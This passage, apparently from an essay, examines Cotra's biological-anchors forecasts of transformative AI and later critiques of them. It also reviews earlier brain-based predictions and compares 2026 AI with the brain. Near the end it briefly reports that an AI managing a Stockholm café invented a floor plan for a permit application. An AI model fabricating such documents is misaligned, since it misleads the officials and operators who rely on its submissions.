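That is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, and it falls within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses.

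Larger networks need more training data. From experiments on existing networks, Cotra estimates that a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many. One data point can be anything from a word to several years of experience, depending on how long the system must act before it is clear whether it did well. Cotra calls that time the horizon length. The total is then

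training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in subjective seconds × number of data points.

She tries this out on an AI that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. It might need 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s, somewhat less than a mouse's brain, and an hour of play before anyone could tell how well it was learning:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

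At 2020 prices, this would have cost $200 million, which may be why nobody had done it.

The same formula gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a transformative system with a horizon of 32 seconds. Cotra uses a range for each quantity instead of a single value, and combining the ranges produces lower medians.

| Horizon | Range | Middle of the range | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
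| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the report, gives rounder figures, 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which are up to a hundred times lower than the report's.

### How long the horizon must be

The horizon length can change the total by seven orders of magnitude, and Cotra regards it as her biggest source of uncertainty.

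The case for a long horizon rests on the idea that a transformative system must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is far less efficient. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. Cotra therefore expects developers to use gradient descent to find a network with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have found such a way of learning for animals, but an animal's ability to learn shows up in its survival over months or years. If developers have to judge networks the same way, each data point will take that long.

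But people often judge an action well before its consequences arrive. Adults praise children for doing homework and brushing their teeth, although the benefits come years later. A long decision can also be broken into short steps that a system learns separately. And short-horizon skills may make up for weaker long-term planning. OpenAI trained its program for the game Dota with a horizon of about two minutes. The program became very strong at games that last about twenty minutes, mainly because its moment-to-moment tactics were good.

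A real system would need a mixture of skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. In one of Cotra's examples, 20% of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, 20% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The average is then 4.4 years. If the share is 80% instead of 20%, the average is 15 minutes, about 150,000 times shorter.

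Later research has helped only a little. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The compute needed rose with the size of the model much as Cotra had assumed, and the multiplier did vary a lot from one environment to another. These results support the form of her equation, but they don't show what multiplier human-level AI would need. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that it is quite hard to get numerical predictions from the idea.

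Language models may be better evidence. Developers train them largely to predict the next word, which takes less than a second to check, yet the models can do work that takes a person hours. This suggests that short-horizon training is less limited than Cotra feared, although developers now train on longer tasks as well. Astral Codex Ten considers the version with a horizon of seconds ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing number that take hours. That argument relies on the length of the tasks a system can do, which is different from the horizon on which it trained.

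### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

Cotra's other anchors avoid some of these steps. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the 10^24 FLOP worked out earlier for a brain's first three decades. She thinks a machine would probably need about a thousand times more, because human artefacts take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts and AI systems need much more data than people. She then rules out amounts of compute that companies could already have afforded, which raises her median to about 10^28 FLOP.

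The evolution anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of every animal that has lived since neurons appeared. Cotra assumes that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for around 10^16 seconds, so the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Developers could surely train such a system with less computation than evolution used, since evolution kept far more worms alive than the search for intelligence required. By this count, AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution, so if evolution were the right comparison, the program should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The evolution anchor is best read as a generous upper estimate, though Cotra leaves a 10% chance that it isn't enough.

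The genome anchor assumes a system that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It uses a horizon of several years, because evolution selected genomes over whole lives. Cotra doubts that developers could design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's. If the theory were right, an AI that learned video games quickly should have cost less than $3 million to train, but nobody had trained one.

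| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The median estimates of the computing power needed for training differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power covers only four, so most of the uncertainty about training comes from how machines learn.

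### Turning FLOP into a date

According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra gets a date by also assuming that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the starting points are that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion.

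Take the medium horizon, which has the most weight. By 2025, the price has halved twice, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they are four times better than in 2020, and the run is worth 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The requirement is 3 × 10^34, which is 1.9 × 10^7 times more, or about 24 doublings. Each year brings half a doubling from spending, 0.4 from prices and 0.4 from algorithms, so the wait is

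24.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 19 years,

and somebody can afford the training run in about 2044. The limit on spending would delay this slightly.

Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 2020 onwards, gives the following dates.

| Efficiency of algorithms | Doublings still needed in 2025 | Doublings per year | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 24.2 | 1.3 | 2044 |
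| Doubles every 1.25 years | 22.2 | 1.7 | 2038 |
| Triples every year | 18.2 | 2.5 | 2032 |

Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by about six years, and tripling efficiency every year brings it forward by about twelve.

Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would change the forecast date by only a few years. If the brain needs ten times as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith thinks, the model in this calculation also has ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as much data, so training takes 63 times as much compute. These six doublings add about four and a half years at Cotra's rate of progress, but only about two and a half if algorithms triple in efficiency every year, because faster progress makes up the difference sooner.

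With all the anchors combined, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She also published conservative and aggressive versions using the same method. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their probabilities for 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux". One reader there compared the framework to a climate model because people can use their own assumptions. Someone who thinks data is scarcer than compute, for example, can raise the compute requirement and make it fall more slowly over time. This flexibility is a good reason to use the framework, but the output is only as good as the assumptions.

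### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 image-recognition contest. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at AlexNet's score, but nobody can measure progress on a system that doesn't exist yet. Such a system may also need separate improvements in vision, language and movement.

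The adjustment was reasonable, but the actual rate was about threefold a year, which was faster than in the study, not slower. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but they still had a lot to discover about the largest models. Together with growth in the compute itself, the threefold improvement made the effective compute of the largest training runs grow 10.7-fold a year.

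*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gives an even higher estimate. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with test scores to find the least compute that any model has used to reach each score. By this measure, the compute needed for a given score halves every two months.

But a 60-fold rate can't simply replace the threefold one. In the calculation above, it would have made the medium-horizon system affordable by 2025. The 60-fold estimate covers "catch-up", in which developers reach a level that an earlier model has reached. They know that it is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs, which the first developer couldn't do. Threefold a year seems the safer figure for predicting when someone will first reach human level, because that depends on the rate at the frontier.

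That rate would fall if compute growth slowed as Whitfill and colleagues modelled, and could rise if AI did more of the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, accounts for AI speeding up research. His best guess was that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as an AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would increase that much in nearly four years, even if AI did not speed up the research.

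### The case for a single lifetime

The lifetime anchor is the closest of Cotra's anchors to the singularity window, because 10^24 FLOP now costs only about $2.4 million. A B200 running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 10^9 seconds, or about 280,000 hours, at $8.50 an hour.

Byrnes defends this anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He argues from four assumptions, which he doesn't fully believe: human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, the algorithm is very different from today's neural networks, people could understand it but don't yet, and someone will eventually work it out. If so, he thinks it plausible (a chance of more than 25%) that training would cost under $10 million, and that developers would have polished, large-scale systems within ten years of the discovery.

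Cotra's main objection was that if 10^24 FLOP or a little more were enough, a rich company could already have trained a transformative system and made an enormous profit. Byrnes replies that a company can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks Cotra's thousandfold penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so the 10^15 FLOP/s includes the computation needed to do a brain's work on a chip.

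Another objection is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so babies may start with some understanding of faces, objects and the structure of language. A lifetime's computation would then leave out most of the training. Byrnes accepts in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that evolution tuned the brain to some extent, but expects a small team of programmers to find suitable settings by trial and error. He thinks one or two full-length training runs might be enough, along with many smaller experiments. If the team needed a thousand full-length runs, the total would rise to 10^27 FLOP and the cost to $2.4 billion, which a large AI company could still afford. So the objection seriously weakens the figure of 10^24 FLOP, but training would remain affordable unless copying evolution's work takes far more than a thousand runs.

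People also learn from far less data than current AI. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly a hundred of Cotra's lifetimes. If Byrnes is right that people need less data because of how the brain learns, a machine that learned the same way should need as little data as a person. Someone who expects human-level AI to come from language models would conclude from the gap that the lifetime figure is far too low. The lifetime anchor therefore still depends on a discovery, because training on 10^24 FLOP becomes enough only after somebody has found out how the brain learns.

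### Cannell's model, in which ability follows training compute

Cannell reached a similar hardware figure in 2022 without assuming the brain has a special algorithm. In his model, the ability of a well-designed brain or network depends mainly on its total training compute, which is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by how long it learns. He estimated this total for a range of animals and AI systems.

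| System | Operations during training or growing up |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, an OpenAI program that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human brain, to age thirty | 10^25 |

Cannell's figure for humans is ten times Cotra's because he equates the brain's sparse activity with about 10^16 FLOP/s of dense arithmetic on a GPU. He extrapolated the growth of training compute to predict AI about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He expected some new algorithms to be necessary, but thought that ideas are easy to come up with and that testing them takes expensive hardware.

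Part of his case is that the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger. Humans separated from other apes too recently for many new brain mechanisms to have evolved, so their extra ability probably came from size, a long childhood, and language, which lets each person learn from what earlier generations worked out. If larger primate brains became more capable without a new design, larger neural networks might too.

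Cannell also disputes that people learn from little data. About 10^7 bits a second reach the brain from the eyes, which comes to 10^16 bits by the age of thirty. GPT-3's training text contained about 5 × 10^12 bits, some 2,000 times less. This usefully corrects comparisons that count only words. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without this visual data, so most of it can't be essential to general intelligence.

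The model's weakest point is its measure of ability. It is hard to say whether a program that can make diamond tools in Minecraft but do nothing else is cleverer than a raven, and a forecaster who already knows the compute figures may be tempted to rank the systems to match. With so few systems and such loose comparisons, a good fit isn't very impressive. Still, Cannell expected large gains from more training compute when many people didn't, and those gains have come.

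### Why brains are so cheap to train

Relative to the computation needed to run it, a brain may take far less to train than an AI. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that raising a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky estimated that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of its work, a ratio about seven orders of magnitude higher.

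Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap but mostly attributes it to differences in the algorithms. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has suggested that people stop learning too early. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a brain with 10^14 synapses should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 16 million years at four tokens a second. Early humans died long before then, so evolution could only produce brains that get very little training for their size. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. People often stop improving at a skill long before they run out of time to practise, and a rule for language models may not apply to the brain.

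The singularity window depends heavily on the answer. If human-level AI has a ratio like the brain's, a group that can afford a modest number of machines that match the brain can also afford to train one. Hardware that matches the brain's running compute would then be nearly enough, and premise 4 would hold. If the ratio is several hundred million, the hardware for training may arrive decades after a single machine matches the brain. Today's AI systems all have very large ratios like this, so those who expect a ratio like the brain's bear the burden of proof.

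### The anchors and the largest training runs

AI companies rarely publish how much compute their largest models take, so outsiders have to estimate it. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold growth each year since then, the rate given earlier for leading language models, would bring the largest runs of 2026 to about 1.6 × 10^27. The New Carlisle data centre could do a little more. Running for a hundred days at a third of its 8-bit speed, it would complete

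1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 8.6 × 10^6 s ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

A reasonable guess is therefore that a leading company can use 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a training run. Cotra's totals assume 2020 methods, so comparing them with this figure requires adjusting for six years of better algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, it has risen 729-fold, and that run is equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods.

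| Anchor | Requirement | A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, counting better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, with Cotra's adjustments | 10^28 | About 200 times more than enough |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 5 times too small |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 14,000 times too small |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 46 million times too small |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 46 billion times too small |

If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median in under a year and the medium-horizon median in about four years. A slowdown in chip production around 2030 would have little effect on the first date but could delay the second. This is a reasonable argument for expecting transformative AI fairly soon, but it depends much more on the growth rate than on estimates of the brain's computing power. It also doesn't support the claim that human-level AI has been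 possible since computers matched the brain.

The unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is the only anchor that developers have already tested. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that computation, training PaLM took more than that in 2022, and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would take 3,000 times as much. Companies have trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and some outperform most people at mathematics and programming, but none can yet do all the intellectual work that people can. So the training methods of the past few years produce general ability less efficiently than a human childhood does. Astral Codex Ten had drawn the same conclusion from GPT-3, remarking that if human-level AI were that easy, someone should have produced it by accident.

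A better method might still need only 10^24 operations, since a brain apparently manages with about that many over a lifetime. If so, companies have had enough hardware for training since at least 2022 but have lacked the method. If current methods succeed, however, the lifetime figure was thousands of times too low as an estimate of what training requires, and human-level AI did not become possible when computers matched the brain's computing power.

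## How earlier forecasts from brain figures turned out

The idea that computers are already good enough for human-level AI goes back at least to the early 1970s. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote that existing machines were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly counted as two Newtons and three Einsteins. The computers available to AI researchers then did about a million operations a second. McCarthy's student Moravec disagreed because he had found that such a machine couldn't do even simple stereo vision in real time. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates of the necessary computing power changed over the next three decades.

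On McCarthy's view, computers have been powerful enough for more than fifty years to run an intelligent program, if someone could discover how to write it. Nobody has proved that the computers of that time couldn't have run one. But the long wait since then is a reason not to predict when AI will arrive from the belief that the hardware is ready.

### Moravec's forecasts, 1974 to 1998

| Written | Operations per second to match the brain | When the hardware would arrive |
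|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | In about twenty years, as a supercomputer |
| 1988 | 10^13 | By about 2010 as a supercomputer, by 2020 or 2030 for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | In the 2020s, for $1,000 |

The first figure came from counting switching operations in the brain. For the second, Moravec scaled up an estimate of the retina's computing power by the number of neurons. For the third, he scaled it up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure tenfold. The target price also fell tenfold between 1988 and 1998, so the two changes together meant that a dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing power. The date still came out at around 2030, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than Moravec expected.

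The forecasts of computing speed were good. Nobody funded an Apollo project for AI, but supercomputers passed 10^12 operations a second by 1997 and 10^13 by 2002, eight years ahead of the 1988 forecast. In 2004, Virginia Tech reached 10^13 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. By 2017, NVIDIA's DGX-1 provided about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $10,000 of its price. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in 2022 for $1,600 (roughly $900 in 1998 dollars), does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. Moravec's last forecast was therefore nearly exact, although the card's price doesn't include the rest of the PC.

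A home computer now has the speed Moravec thought a human mind needed, but not the memory. In 1998 he observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he expected this to continue because customers would insist on it. The brain seemed to have the same ratio, with 10^14 bytes and 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less than the brain figure.

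Moravec also misjudged how much anyone would spend on the hardware. He thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available, so he expected AI to wait until hardware matching the brain cost about $1,000. Companies have instead built data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, because what a machine has learned can be copied, as Moravec noted in the same essay. He imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would do the learning once and pass the results on to every robot. Developers now do something similar when they train a model and run many copies of it, though the training machines are far more than a thousand times larger than one copy needs.

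In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots running 10^14 instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His forecast allowed two or three decades between the hardware becoming cheap and robots becoming as intelligent as people, and it can't be proved wrong until 2050.

### Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as the low end of a range. The philosopher got the high end from a count of signals:

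10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17 operations per second.

Bostrom's firing rate is at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's, and correcting it alone would lower his result from 10^17 operations a second to 10^15 or less. He did say the true value might be much lower than 10^17 but could hardly be much higher. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months from then on, supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. They actually reached 10^14 in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018.

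Bostrom concluded that superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive in the first third of the century. For the software, he expected researchers to copy the brain's way of learning, which he thought might rely on as few as two or three rules. He thought neuroscientists were "not very far from knowing what these rules are". He doubted backpropagation, the method developers still use to work out how to adjust a network's parameters, because it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. His forecast about software was wrong, since neuroscientists still don't know the brain's rules and developers have used backpropagation to train networks with a trillion parameters. He was right about the hardware, and may still be right about the date.

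Kurzweil was less accurate about hardware. In 1999, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005, he lowered this to 10^16. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. In 2026, $1,000 buys less than 10^15 calculations a second, even with 8-bit numbers.

The better-known date of 2045 comes from a comparison with all of humanity, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. If ten billion people each do 10^16 calculations a second, together they do 10^26. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending $10^12 a year on computers:

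10^12 ÷ 1,000 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.

Each year's new computers would then match the combined brainpower of everyone alive. Kurzweil forecast that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new computers would be a billion times more powerful than all of humanity, which he called the singularity. AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion times, since matching all of humanity every year already sounds disruptive. The price forecast is also far off. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in about thirteen years would require nearly a fivefold improvement every year. At the 27% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured, it would take 87 years.

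Kurzweil knew that hardware wasn't enough and called the software "even more critical". He thought it would come from studying the brain, because scanner resolution was doubling each year and understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never converts this growth into a number of years, so his argument can't show that the software would be ready in time. He predicted human-level AI for 2029 and bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges couldn't tell it from a person in conversation. Chatbots already pass short versions of the test, but Kurzweil's bet uses a harder one. If he wins, the computing power will have cost far more than he predicted, and the software will have drawn little on brain scans.

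In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg extended the trend in supercomputers in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He projected that the first machine to do 10^18 FLOP/s would arrive in 2019, a target IBM was then discussing. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it coming between 2018 and 2036. The year he thought most likely, 2025, has passed without human-level AI, but his 90% range still looks sensible.

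Bostrom and Kurzweil expected neuroscience to provide the design. Only Legg explained how faster computers would help even without it. They would let researchers search through more possible programs, and more of those programs would be usable because they wouldn't need to be as efficient. Legg's explanation fits the past fifteen years better.

These forecasters predicted the speed of supercomputers to within a few years, sometimes predicting slower progress than occurred. They did worse on memory, and Kurzweil did worse on price. Nobody can yet say their dates for AI were wrong, except for the peak of Legg's curve, because they all chose dates decades away.

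### Cotra's forecast six years later

Cotra's 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive from the compute needed to train it, with a median in the early 2050s. In 2022, she moved her own median to 2040. In a February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that most of the report's assumptions held up but one bad number made its forecast inaccurate.

Alexander relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. She had ignored the fact that companies might train each model for longer. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Her rate for algorithmic progress was 1.3-fold, and the real one was 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that explains

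log(3 ÷ 1.3) ÷ log(10.7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 77%

of the error. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which had a median of 2043, and got 2030.

The anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that removing all of them except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would also have moved the date by only a few years. So the best-known forecast based on the brain went wrong mainly for a reason unrelated to its estimate of the brain.

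Alexander's praise for the corrected model needs some caution, because he judges its 2030 forecast by its agreement with other forecasts, saying that it "matches the current vibes". AGI hasn't arrived, and if it takes until 2050, Cotra's original forecast will look better than the corrected one. The verdict on the growth rates is secure, however, because those have been measured.

She also understated the uncertainty. The original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as people now commonly expect. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had explained why in an earlier critique. The model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the rate at which prices fall, although both were uncertain and could change over time. Using a range for each would have given more weight to early dates and shown how much the forecast depended on these two rates.

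*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the cancelling of the anchors is alarming rather than reassuring. It imagines an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth next year, but whose lowest scenario is the return of Christ and whose highest is the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. A prime minister who learned this would wonder about the rest of the forecast, even if told that the two scenarios cancel out. The essay also makes a more general point about estimates that multiply several rough guesses together. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But the method fails if even one guess has no connection with the truth, and averaging several such estimates doesn't help.

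The essay also disputes Alexander's claim that no new method upset the model. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. One reader replied that this doesn't change much, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Later evidence goes against that reply. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a Redwood Research analysis of the tasks METR uses, which found that the AIs' cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge as the tasks became longer. The success of long reasoning counts somewhat in favour of Yudkowsky, who had warned that new methods would overtake Cotra's model, though developers used it in addition to ever-larger training runs.

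### Whether the answer came first

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, less charitably, that social pressure may have largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. In that case, even if she had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do, not of deceit. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world.

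Alexander replied that she had little choice because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, and that the forecast would still have been much too late if she had adjusted the study's result upwards instead of downwards. The study's halving time of 16 months is about 1.7-fold progress a year, well short of threefold, so he is right about that number. But the commenter pointed out that the 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable person could therefore have got an earlier date from the same model in 2020.

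Some evidence points the other way. Cotra's revision and the first working version of Davidson's model both came before ChatGPT, which did the most to change public opinion. In 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, of letting a 30-year median control its funding. In the discussion that followed, an engineer who worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021. A former grantee agreed that a 30-year median was roughly the organisation's view in 2020, but thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people prefer to prepare for the cases where AI comes soon.

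Nobody can know what Cotra would have done with a different number. But the commenter's suspicion applies to brain-based forecasts in general, because forecasters have so many reasonable options to choose from. Moravec's figure rose a hundredfold in 24 years, and scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by neuron count changed the estimate by a factor of ten.

A reader named David Schneider-Joseph found a different weakness, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats. To judge how far AI was behind the brain in efficiency, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. One such estimate put AI about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind. This approach hardly measures AI, because most of the comparisons had nothing to do with the AI methods of 2020. They would have given much the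 same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though the AI methods of those years were, or will be, very different.

### The AI of late 2026 beside the brain

Forecasters from Moravec to Cotra had to guess what a machine could do with as much computing power as a brain, but people can now observe this directly. AI companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes rough estimates for GPT-5, released in 2025, that Anthropic's AI Claude compiled. The training figure originally comes from Epoch AI.

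| | GPT-5 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 1 to 2 × 10^12 parameters | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses |
| Computation to write or speak at four tokens a second | About 10^12 FLOP/s | About 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) |
| Computation to train or grow up | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

The estimate of the computation needed to run GPT-5 assumes that it uses about 10^11 of its parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter. On these estimates, GPT-5 stores 50 to 1,000 times fewer numbers than the brain and does about a thousandth of the arithmetic, but took fifty times as much computation to train. Newer models are bigger, and Wiblin reports a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has about five times as many parameters as the company's previous models. Even a model ten times the size of GPT-5 would do only about 10^13 FLOP/s when producing text at the speed of speech.

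Models that reason at length produce far more text than a person would speak, so the cost of finished work gives a fairer comparison. If a person's work costs $100 an hour, the 3% figure means that the AI's share of the bill is $3. Wiblin puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70%, which leaves at most about 90 cents for the hardware. At $8.50 an hour, that rents about a tenth of a B200, or roughly

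0.9 ÷ 8.5 × 4.5 × 10^15 ≈ 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

Large companies pay less for chips than this, so the true figure could be a few times higher. It could also be lower, because chips rarely reach their full speed when they generate text. Either way, AI now does hours of skilled programming with roughly the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate, or less. Estimates of 10^17 and above are clearly too high for this kind of work.

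AI's results in mathematics are impressive too, but they are less useful for estimating how much computing power such work takes. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model was an ordinary language model and used no mathematical software. It worked through the possible ways to disprove the conjecture until only one was left, and it borrowed a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same kind of proof but gave up because it was so laborious. OpenAI hadn't said how much computation it used on this and other open problems, so outsiders can't compare that amount with a brain's.

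Elsewhere, AI systems do poorly at things that ordinary people manage. Wiblin describes several tests from the first half of 2026. In a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models ended with around $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. In a new test of month-long office projects, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement about 3% of the time. Anthropic has since released better models, and most new cafés fail under human managers too, but these results are still much weaker than AI's results in mathematics.

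A shortage of running compute is probably not the main reason AI does badly at running a café, though someone who accepts a high estimate of the brain's computing power could argue that it is. According to Wiblin, AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can then train it on huge numbers of attempts. A café manager's decisions may take months to prove right or wrong. AI also costs about 3% as much as people, so a company could give a model thirty times as long to think without paying more than a human wage. Wiblin expects only a single jump in performance from that, and not always a large one. The main problem might instead be a lack of memory, or of the ability to keep learning on the job.

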